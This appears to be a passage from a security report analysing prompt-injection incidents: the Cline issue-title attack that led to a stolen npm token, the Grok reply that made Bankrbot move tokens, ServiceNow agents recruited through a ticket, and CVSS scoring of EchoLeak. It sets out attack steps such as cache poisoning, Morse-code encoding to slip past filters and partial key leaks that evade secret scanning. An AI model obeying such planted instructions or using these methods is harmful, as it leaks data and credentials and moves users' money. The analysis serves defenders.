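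### How a framework's flaw spreads

A mistake in a framework's default behaviour affects every application that uses the default. An attacker can study the framework's public source code once and try the same method on all of them, instead of having to find a separate mistake in each application. SecureLayer7 points out that even applications built according to Spring AI's documentation were vulnerable.

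A flaw in a popular framework can reach many applications. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) reports that Chainlit, a chatbot framework, had 7.3 million downloads by January, including more than 220,000 in a single week. Chainlit's flaws did not involve model output, but they also reached applications through the framework. Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, which are bookmarks that show interest. Neither figure counts vulnerable applications. Automated systems download the same package many times, and the Semantic Kernel filter flaw affected only agents that used one kind of store in one way. Nobody has published a count of those agents.

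A shared framework also makes the fix easier to write. Microsoft corrected the filter once, and users could install the new version without redesigning their agents. But each user had to install it, whereas Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, which protected customers at once. A company running a Semantic Kernel agent first has to learn that its product contains the framework, which may be hard if a contractor built the product. Microsoft now directs developers to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, according to the project notes reproduced by Meterian, but companies that see no reason to move may keep running old agents on old versions.

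Microsoft advises developers to treat any argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Developers can do this in their own functions, but they would have to read the framework's code to find out what it does with an argument.

Upgrading does not remove anything an attacker has already installed, so Microsoft tells operators to check the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version for signs such as an agent's process starting a command line. A hotel agent has no reason to start one, but the sign is much less useful for coding agents, which do so routinely because their developers gave them a shell.

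## Cline: a GitHub issue title that led to an unauthorised software release

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, gave shell access to a model that read bug reports from the public. Eight weeks later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline. The maintainers' settings had allowed model output to become a command, whereas in Semantic Kernel this was possible because of programming mistakes.

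### Workflows and the credentials they hold

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an issue. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, runs jobs for a project at set times or in response to events, such as someone opening an issue. A file called a workflow lists the jobs. One workflow might test each proposed change, while another builds and publishes the program every night.

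Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. A runner may receive the project's code, keys to cloud services, and tokens (secret strings that work like passwords) for changing the project on GitHub and for publishing new releases (Microsoft, 2026). Anyone who steals a publishing token can release software under the project's name, and users whose copies update automatically will install it.

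Workflows used to run only fixed commands. Some now also run a model to sort issues, review changes or answer questions, because maintainers have more of this work than they can handle. The model reads text from strangers on a machine that may hold valuable credentials.

### A model with a shell

Cline runs inside code editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and as a separate command-line program. Its developers had announced five million installs. On 21 December they added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that Claude could investigate and reply before a maintainer did.

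The workflow used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub. By default, the tool works only for people with permission to change the project's code, but Cline's maintainers opened it to every GitHub user. Their workflow pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Cline's account of the incident, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

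Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) calls the issue title an indirect injection route. That label is less clear-cut here than for a planted email, because the person who writes the title also starts the model. But the model has permissions that person lacks.

### From the title to a command

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could use an issue's title to obtain Cline's publishing tokens. He disclosed the method on 9 February 2026, after trying for more than five weeks to get a reply from Cline.

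The title he tested imitated an error message and told Claude to install a helper package, then carry on sorting the issue. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's repository but led to code that the attacker controlled. GitHub lets anyone make a copy, called a fork, of a public project. According to Snyk, it also serves code saved in a fork through the original project's address, even after the fork's owner deletes it.

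Claude installed the package with npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages. A package can include a script that npm runs before installation. The attacker put the harmful commands there, so they were never in Claude's input. Someone checking Claude's output would have found a routine installation from what looked like Cline's repository. As with the helpdesk refund, the output was well formed, but nothing checked who had really made the request.

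Khan tested this step on his own mirror of the repository, using his own Anthropic key and a workflow he had changed slightly to produce more detailed logs. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command every time, though Khan does not say how many times he tried. He did not run the attack against Cline's real repository.

### From the command to the publishing tokens

Once npm ran the script, the attacker could run programs on the machine, and the rest of the attack did not involve Claude.

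That machine held little of value. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the only other secret directly exposed was Cline's Anthropic key. The publishing tokens were in a different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night at about 2 am UTC, but the two workflows shared a cache.

A cache stores files so that jobs don't have to download them each time. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its own jobs never use one. Cline's nightly workflow ran third-party packages from the cache as part of the build, so an attacker who could replace those packages from the issue-sorting machine would also control the nightly build.

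GitHub does not let anyone overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue-sorting workflow had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. It used to do this once a day, but since 20 November 2025 it has done it immediately. The attacker's script could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to remove the genuine packages, and save its own files under their names. Khan had already written a tool, Cacheract, that did all this in a single run.

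The nightly workflow found its packages by a name computed from the file that lists Cline's dependencies. According to a comment in the workflow, it reused packages only if the list matched exactly. This protected against out-of-date packages but not forged ones, because the workflow checked only the list, not the packages. The list was public, so an attacker could work out the right name.

The forged files could then send out three tokens, for npm, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, another extension marketplace. Cline's maintainers had kept the cache out of the workflow for production releases, but this did not help because the nightly tokens could also publish production releases. Both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline released its nightly and production extensions under one publisher. An npm token can be limited to one package, but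 Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

Attackers can exploit build systems in these ways without a language model. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan describes using Cacheract to get from an ordinary script injection to a token belonging to Angular, a widely used web framework. Snyk compares the Cline case with an attack on the Ultralytics AI library in December 2024, in which a misconfigured workflow let attackers put code into the build and publish malicious packages. At Cline, an attacker could get in easily through the model. Khan points out that without it, an attacker would usually have had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find a flaw in the build scripts.

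### The report and the wrong token

Khan sent Cline a private report through GitHub on 1 January 2026 and emailed its security address the same day. He wrote to one of its developers on 8 January and to its chief executive on 18 January. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. Two days later he published his findings, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes. It later told him that its response to his first report had been "unacceptable".

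Cline's developers also began replacing the publishing tokens on 9 February. They replaced the two marketplace tokens correctly, but on npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to Rizwan, they checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token was not listed there.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. He forwarded it to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing token. It had also checked its past releases, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. This check could not show whether a stolen token still worked, since whoever held it might not have used it.

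Cline also told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. That approval applied to Cline's own release workflow, but someone with the npm token could publish a version without running the workflow.

### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), says the publisher had added a script that ran after Cline was installed and installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Cline's developers compared the package with the previous release and found the program itself unchanged.

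The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that earlier releases had come from GitHub with a signed record of how they were built, but a user account had published this one without such a record. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, just over eight hours after it was published. Cline also revoked the correct token.

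Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* gives the figure as roughly 4,000 developer systems but, as with Chainlit, download counts can include the same machine many times. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains, another family of code editors, were unaffected.

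OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Likhith considered its secret installation dangerous because it runs a background service that could give an attacker lasting access. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that installing the package does not install or start this service, and he rated the overall impact as low. The added script contained only the installation command, which supports Plate's assessment. The command specified the latest version of OpenClaw, which should have had the fix for a serious flaw that Likhith mentions.

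The advisory rates the incident as low severity, which is reasonable given the harm users suffered. But an attacker could have used the same token to publish a version of the command-line program that stole its users' passwords and source code. If the marketplace tokens had also remained valid, the attacker could have sent malicious code to the extension's much larger user base.

### What is known about the theft

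Cline has confirmed that the publisher used a token exposed by the vulnerability. The evidence for how the publisher got the token is strong but incomplete.

The security researcher Michael Bargury found a deleted GitHub issue by searching GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes how an account called glthub-actions opened the issue on 28 January and put an instruction for Claude to install a package in its title. The account's name imitates "github-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the first i. The package contained a script that would download and run another program. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed its title to "user error".

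The title closely resembled one that Khan had tried in his public mirror on 2 January. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably watching Khan's activity on GitHub. If so, Khan's testing revealed the method weeks before he meant to disclose it.

From 31 January to 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract. He believes someone had planted files in the cache, though he could not tell whether they got in through the issue-sorting model. The anonymous email arrived on 10 February, and the release a week later confirmed its claim about npm.

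The simplest explanation is that the January issue led to the planted files, and that these sent the token to the person who published version 2.3.0. But Bargury could not recover the program that the script downloaded, so there is no public copy to show what it did. No public record shows the token leaving the nightly workflow, either. Rizwan describes the route only as one an attacker could have taken, and attributes the release to "a third party".

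It is also uncertain whether one person was responsible for both the January issue and the February release. Bargury's article attributes both to glthub-actions with high confidence, but his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether someone else obtained the token and published the release. He thinks the account belonged to a researcher looking for bugs, because the release did little harm and the account had recently tested a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for such researchers. This is plausible, but nobody has identified the account's owner, so the motive remains a guess.

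Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The unauthorised release appeared then, but the theft almost certainly happened earlier. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within half an hour of the disclosure, so a thief who first learned of the method from Khan's article would have had very little time to use it.

### Other projects with the same arrangement

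The danger was public knowledge before Cline added its workflow. Seventeen days earlier, on 4 December 2025, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported research by the security company Aikido on a flaw the company called PromptPwnd. Aikido had found workflows that put text from issues or proposed changes into a model's prompt and gave the model tools and privileged tokens.

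Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd*, Aikido's own account, that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It also affected Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Using a private copy of the repository and test credentials, Aikido showed that an issue could make Gemini write secret tokens into the issue's text, where anyone could read them. Google fixed the repository within four days of Aikido's report.

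Gemini could run only four kinds of shell command, which printed text and viewed, edited or commented on issues. An attacker could not have used these to install a program, which is what happened at Cline, but editing an issue was enough to publish a secret.

Daelman called the setting that opens Claude Code Action to every GitHub user "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the issue with a tool instead of receiving it in the prompt. Following Snyk's advice never to paste titles directly into a prompt would therefore have done little to protect Cline, because a model that sorts issues has to read them somehow.

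Aikido's figures do not show how common the problem is. Daelman does not say how many repositories the company examined, and he notes that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route for an attack. Aikido also sells a scanner for such flaws. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) covers 1,033 reusable workflow components that use AI, but this is the number studied, not the number found vulnerable. The paper separates attacks in which the agent acts on a stranger's text, as at Cline, from those in which the model's answer passes into a later script. A maintainer who removes the model's tools stops the first kind but may overlook the second.

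Tests that only simulate an agent's tools can miss the weaknesses that mattered at Cline, such as the permissions a workflow receives. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) therefore ran real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They tested eleven attacks across five workflows from four AI providers. Two of the attacks, which used configuration files, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

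Microsoft has also seen people try such injections in public repositories. In one case, an issue disguised as a feature request got a model to propose adding a hidden script to a documentation site. The script would have run in visitors' browsers, like the scripts in chatbot replies, but only after a person or an automated process had accepted the change. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

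### Where one change would have broken the path

Cline's maintainers could have interrupted the attack at four points before the attacker stole the token. For each point, the table shows what the attacker could still have done if the maintainers had made a change only there.

| Point in the attack | Change | What the attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the model | Run it only for people who can change Cline's code | Open an issue and hope that a maintainer runs Claude on it |
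| Running a command | Give the model no shell and no way to edit files | Distort Claude's replies, and perhaps steal the Anthropic key |
| Reaching the release workflow | Download packages afresh for every release | Control the temporary machine and steal the Anthropic key |
| Using the tokens | Publish nightly versions under a separate publisher and package name | Publish a malicious nightly version |

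**No public trigger.** By default, members of the public could not trigger Claude, so Cline's maintainers only had to keep that setting. But doing so would have defeated much of the workflow's purpose, which was to have Claude answer strangers before a maintainer had to. A maintainer could read an issue before starting Claude, but might not see everything in it. Microsoft found instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub hides from readers but passes on to the model. The Next Web also reports a later attack on Claude Code Action in which someone changes a trusted user's issue after the workflow has started but before Claude reads it.

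Cline could have removed the model's shell access with little loss, since sorting issues does not require it. Khan also recommends removing the tools for writing and editing files, since the model could otherwise alter a file that a later step runs. Even a tool that only reads files needs limits. In April 2026, Microsoft's researchers found that Claude Code Action hid secrets from shell commands but not from its file-reading tool, which could open a system file containing the Anthropic key. They had Claude leave out the key's first few characters, which got past both its resistance to revealing the key and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

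Without a shared cache, the attacker could not have reached the publishing tokens, even with full control of the first machine. The same would have been true of an attacker who got in without using the model. Khan estimates that removing the cache would add a few minutes of build time. Cline has since stopped using it in all workflows that handle publishing credentials.

A maintainer who examined only the issue-sorting workflow could easily have missed this connection. Microsoft advises judging each workflow by a rule much like the lethal trifecta, except that it counts the ability to change things as well as to send data out. Cline's issue-sorting workflow broke this rule, but the only secret it visibly put at risk was an Anthropic key, and the more valuable tokens were in another workflow that never read issues.

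Separate tokens for nightly and production releases would have limited the damage without preventing the theft. People who had chosen the nightly version would still have been at risk, but the attacker could not have used the nightly tokens to publish a production release.

After the theft, Cline could still have prevented the release by revoking the right npm token. It now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. It also now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and has no long-lived npm tokens. Under trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from an approved GitHub workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. Likhith found that Cline's releases before the attack had already used this method. The attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token, as Plate (2026) also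 inferred, because npm still accepted one.

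## Grok and Bankrbot: one system's reply taken as another system's payment order

On 4 May 2026, a wallet linked to the account of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, lost 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000, because another company's bot treated one of Grok's public replies as a payment order. Unlike the model that Cline's maintainers had given a shell, Grok had no payment tool and could only write a reply.

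Bankrbot, a bot from the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts on X. A user tags it and writes in ordinary language what to send, swap or create.

### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. In March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created it. Sixteen more tokens followed. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), a share of the trading fees went to the wallet associated with Grok, which soon collected more than half a million dollars.

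At that time, an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could launch a new token. Grok's wallet did not have enough, so someone from Bankr's community sent it more. An outsider could therefore give Grok's account a new ability by sending it tokens.

The wallet lost money on the day DRB launched. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user manipulated Grok into handing over trading fees worth about 4 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Bankr's anonymous founder, 0xDeployer, then announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok. The Block covered this decision and quoted the founder as saying Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", but did not mention the loss. Peaster wrote within a week of the events and linked to posts by both Grok and the founder, so his account is credible, though it is the only contemporary account of the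 loss.

### The transfer of 4 May 2026

By 2026 Bankr had a membership scheme called the Bankr Club. Members hold a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique item recorded on a blockchain, and any wallet holding one can use more of Bankrbot's tools. According to John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers until the attacker sent it a membership NFT.

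The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code and asked for a translation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) adds that the attacker reportedly asked Grok to relay the message to Bankrbot. Grok replied publicly in plain English, tagging Bankrbot and asking it to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. Bankrbot checked that Grok's wallet held the membership NFT, as Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* describes, then signed and broadcast the transfer. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X account within minutes. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* notes that none of this required a flaw in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

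Bankr's decision of March 2025 should have prevented the transfer. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, explained that an earlier version of the agent had a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, but the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. *Encoded Prompt Injection* (Mehta, 2026) says instead that the gifted NFT let the attacker bypass the rule. Mehta, chief technology officer of the security company Cequence, offers no evidence for this, and 0xDeployer is better placed to know what the code contained.

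#### What was lost and what came back

The number of tokens is certain because the transfer is publicly recorded on Base, the blockchain that Bankr uses, but estimates of their value vary. Each token was worth about 0.006 cents, and a difference of a thousandth of a cent in the token price changes the total by $30,000.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with DRB's holders. Some reports described the remaining 20% as an informal reward for finding the bug. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called it theft. The group told BeInCrypto, for *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, that the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

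| Account | Value at the time | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | $155,000–200,000 | 80%, according to Bankr |
| BeInCrypto | About $174,000 | 80%, according to Bankr |
| AMBCrypto | $155,000–180,000 | 80–88%, not fully verified |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 | No figure |
| Cryptoast | About $210,000 | No figure |

The accounts agree that Grok wrote a transfer request and Bankrbot carried it out. They are less certain about the attacker's message, which apparently nobody saved before its author deleted it. CryptoSlate could not examine the message but says it may have combined Morse code with other tricks. Bankr's statement, quoted by BeInCrypto, says only that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. CryptoSlate also suggests that the membership NFT was already in the wallet when the attacker found it, while most other accounts say the attacker sent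 it. Neither point changes the explanation of why the payment went through.

### The account's authority and the stranger's words

Grok translated a piece of text, an ordinary task for a chatbot. Bankrbot took the reply as a clear request from an account entitled to move the money, and made the transfer. Mehta argues that Grok did its job correctly and that the failure came when Bankrbot accepted the reply as if a trusted person had written it.

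Bankrbot's design assumed that a post expresses the wishes of the account's owner. That is reasonable for a person's account, since people choose what they post and an impostor usually has to steal a password. But Grok's account replies to strangers, who can largely decide what a reply contains by asking for a translation. Someone with no right to the money could therefore issue a payment order through an account that had the authority to pay. A stricter identity check would not have prevented this, because the post did come from Grok.

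This was insecure output handling in the broad sense, like the helpdesk's refunds. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) classifies the incident as prompt injection and excessive agency, which also fits, because the membership NFT had given the wallet more power than anyone at xAI had requested.

Bankrbot was the sink here, but unlike a browser or a database, it accepts ordinary language, so the attacker needed only an English sentence from Grok. xAI and Bankr also did not need to have connected their products. Mehta describes a tool-calling layer between them, but according to Bankr and CryptoSlate, Bankrbot just read Grok's public posts. An xAI developer who listed all of Grok's tools to see what harm a planted instruction could do would therefore have had no reason to include a payment service.

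It is also unclear who should have been managing the wallet. 0xDeployer said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI, that whoever controls Grok's X account controls it, and that Bankr does not hold its keys. Vadim, an AI agent specialist quoted by Cryptoast, replied in effect that Bankr had operational control because its software executed whatever appeared in Grok's feed. Both descriptions can be true. xAI could have managed the wallet by logging in as Grok, though there is no sign that it did, and Bankr's software would spend the wallet's money in response to a post.

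### ServiceNow: a ticket that recruits other agents

Bankrbot and Grok came from different companies, and nobody had planned for them to work together. ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use for support tickets and internal records, designed its agents to cooperate. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni showed that an outsider's text could exploit that cooperation too.

ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, has a feature called agent discovery. If one agent cannot complete a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can. Discovery works only if the underlying language model supports it, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is marked as discoverable. All three conditions hold by default. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join the same team automatically, often without the administrator realising it.

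Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads support tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. The test went as follows:

1. The ordinary user opens a ticket. Its description tells any agent reading it to copy the description of another, confidential ticket into this one before continuing, and to find other agents if it cannot do this itself.
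2. The administrator asks the sorting agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent reads the instruction, and the system brings in the record-management agent to carry it out.
4. The ordinary user opens their own ticket and reads the confidential text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, and its access controls stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket directly. But Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, in this case an administrator. As in the Gemini calendar attack, the software copied private text to a place the attacker was allowed to read.

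In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send the contents of records to an outside address. He does not say how often the attacks succeeded. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. This is slightly misleading, because the low-privileged party in the ticket test was the person who wrote the ticket. Both agents worked for the administrator, and the sorting agent gained a tool for changing records from the other agent.

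This makes the danger easy to miss in a review. An administrator who examined only the sorting agent would see only that it reads and summarises tickets. With discovery on, it can also use the abilities of every agent it can call, much as Cline's issue-sorting workflow could reach the release tokens through a shared cache.

#### "As designed"

Costello showed ServiceNow's security team the attack and a draft of his article. The company answered that the system was operating as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. It updated its documentation to explain the behaviour and emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, crediting Costello and AppOmni, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow does fix what it regards as bugs. It had quickly repaired another flaw Costello's team found, which let an attacker who knew a user's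 email address impersonate that user.

Costello agreed that this was expected behaviour under certain default settings, but he told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". He thinks the only real fix is to have a person approve what the agents do, though he concedes that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. Failing that, he wants communication between agents to be off by default.

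ServiceNow has a reasonable case for the feature, since several specialised agents may well do better work than one general agent, and they have to call each other to do it. Its case for turning the feature on by default is weaker. Customers who need it could switch it on themselves, while the default exposes customers who never read the documentation to a risk they didn't choose. AppOmni also has a commercial interest. On 19 November it announced a paid product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025), which Costello's article recommends. But his main advice is to change settings that customers already have, which costs them nothing.

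### Why a filter would not have been enough

Escaping and format checks would not have stopped either attack, because Grok's reply was an ordinary transfer request and the text copied into the ticket was a valid description.

Searching the incoming message for malicious instructions is more promising but unreliable. A filter for the English phrase would miss it in Morse code, and adding a Morse decoder would still let other encodings through. Mehta argues that developers cannot block every encoding without breaking the assistant, because people use it to decode text. He sells a product that checks agents' actions, but his argument holds regardless of that.

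CryptoSlate suggests checking the decoded text before Grok publishes it and removing anything that looks like a command to a tool. Encoding would not hide a command from this check, because the decoded text is in plain English. A rule against tagging Bankrbot would have stopped this attack. But to prevent similar attacks through other bots, xAI would have to know which bots on X act on posts and what wording each accepts, and new ones can appear at any time.

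Bankr was in a better position because it knew exactly which posts its software would obey. Its old rule was simple and did not depend on understanding the message, and Bankr has now restored it in a stronger form. The rule protects Grok's wallet as long as Bankr keeps it in the next rewrite, but it protects other AI accounts that answer strangers and have Bankr wallets only if Bankr knows about them.

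### Checks where the money moves

Controls on the payment itself work regardless of what the message contains or which account posts it, but they have to be implemented in ordinary code that the model cannot override.

With **a list of approved recipients** set up in advance by the wallet's owner, Bankrbot would have refused the payment because the attacker's address was not on the list. The attacker could still have caused a payment to someone on the list, but would have gained nothing unless that person was an accomplice. The owner must be the only one who can add recipients, because if a post on X could do it, the attacker would get Grok to write that post first.

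A spending limit caps the theft but does not prevent it. With a limit of $1,000 a day, an attacker would have needed 174 days to take $174,000, and someone would probably have noticed. The limit needs to cover total spending over a period as well as each payment, since otherwise the attacker can have Grok repeat the request. Limits matter more for cryptocurrency than for most payments because no bank can reverse the transfer. DRB's holders recovered most of the money only by pressuring the thief.

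A payment confirmation has to reach the wallet's owner through a channel the attacker cannot write to, such as a separate wallet app, and it has to show the amount and the recipient. If Bankrbot had replied on X asking Grok to confirm, the attacker could have asked Grok to say yes. No one at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so no one would have answered a separate request and the payment would have stalled, which would have been the right result.

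ServiceNow already offers something similar. In supervised mode, an agent shows the user each action and waits for approval. The administrator in Costello's test would have seen that an agent asked to categorise one ticket was about to copy text from another. AppOmni recommends this mode for every tool that can change records or send email. It also warns about a system setting, off by default, that overrides supervised mode and lets an agent with even one autonomous tool run all its tools without asking. AppOmni also advises customers to split agents into small teams by task, so that an agent that reads strangers' tickets cannot call one that edits records. A planted instruction could then misuse only the agents on the team that reads it.

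Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and recipient lists, and after the theft the company pointed owners to further controls. One restricts which internet addresses can use an account's API key, but it would not have helped because the order arrived as a post on X. Another stops Bankrbot from acting on an account's replies on X, which would have blocked the transfer. But owners have to turn these protections on, and Bankr creates wallets automatically, including for accounts whose owners may never look at the wallets. Bankr could instead leave payment by post off in every new wallet until the owner logs in and enables it.

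## How severe and how common the combination is

EchoLeak, the unauthorised Cline release and the theft from Grok's wallet became well known because they were serious or instructive. They therefore cannot show that weak output handling usually makes prompt injection worse, or that the two often occur together. Severity scores give some evidence of the harm, and a survey of the public web gives some evidence of frequency.

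### What a severity score measures

Most entries in the public CVE catalogue have a CVSS score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, the base score reflects qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. The scorer rates the flaw on eight properties, and a formula calculates the score from those ratings.

GCVE reproduces the ratings Microsoft gave EchoLeak. The weights come from FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*.

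| Property | Question | EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker strike? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success need special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Does the victim have to take part? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component's own authority? | Changed | Selects the formula |
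| Confidentiality | How much private data is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | Does the service stop working? | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute, combines the first four weights into a measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The last three weights give the impact. The formula first combines them, then applies the version for a changed scope:

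1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.292

CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3, the score in EchoLeak's record. CVSS calls any score of 9 or more critical.

If the email had still misled Copilot, but Copilot's page had loaded no images and displayed no working links, the attacker could have distorted the reply but received no data. Nobody has published a score for this hypothetical flaw, but a scorer could reasonably rate confidentiality as none, integrity as low and scope as unchanged. The impact is 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.412, and adding 3.887 for exploitability gives 5.299, which rounds up to a medium score of 5.3. Most of the difference from the actual score comes from confidentiality, since the score would still have been only 5.8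 if the scope had stayed "changed".

Removing the injection has a larger effect. Copilot's page would still load images unsafely, but a stranger could not get private text into an image's address. If the unsafe page gave an attacker no other advantage, it would have no impact, and any flaw with no impact scores 0 under the formula.

The CVSS calculation is consistent with the helpdesk example, but it is not independent proof, because the formula's designers chose how much weight to give lost data. CVSS also does not measure financial loss, and a manipulated reply that persuaded a clerk to pay a false invoice could cost a company more than a leaked email subject line.

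### Why the scores disagree

NIST scores many of the CVEs in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) itself. It gave EchoLeak 7.5 because it judged that the scope had not changed and that the attacker could not alter anything. With that score, the gap between EchoLeak and the hypothetical misled reply shrinks from 4 points to 2.2.

The complexity rating is also open to argument. Microsoft rated it as low, although the attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email for one of the employee's questions, which the attacker could not control. Changing that rating to high would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. CISA, which makes a separate assessment, also changed its rating of EchoLeak's technical impact, from partial on 11 June 2025, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), to total three days later, according to GCVE's record.

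Press accounts disagreed about SearchLeak's severity score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, whereas The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* said both gave 6.5. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site CVEfeed, supports The Hacker News. On 8 June the NVD added its own ratings, which differed from Microsoft's only in classing the attack as needing no action from the victim. That looks like a mistake, since the victim had to click a link.

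The NVD gives EchoLeak and SearchLeak the same score, while Microsoft's scores for them differ by 2.8 points. The click that SearchLeak requires explains only part of that difference. Microsoft also rated the scope as changed for EchoLeak and unchanged for SearchLeak, although both attacks used another Microsoft service to pass the data on. A changed scope would have raised SearchLeak's score from 6.5 to 7.4. Microsoft does not explain the choice in its advisory.

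Differences of a point or two between such flaws therefore mean little, and flaws with equal scores can differ greatly. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which scored 5.3 because it was hard to exploit and needed the victim's help. It could still leak a lot of private data, whereas the hypothetical flaw with the same score leaked none.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

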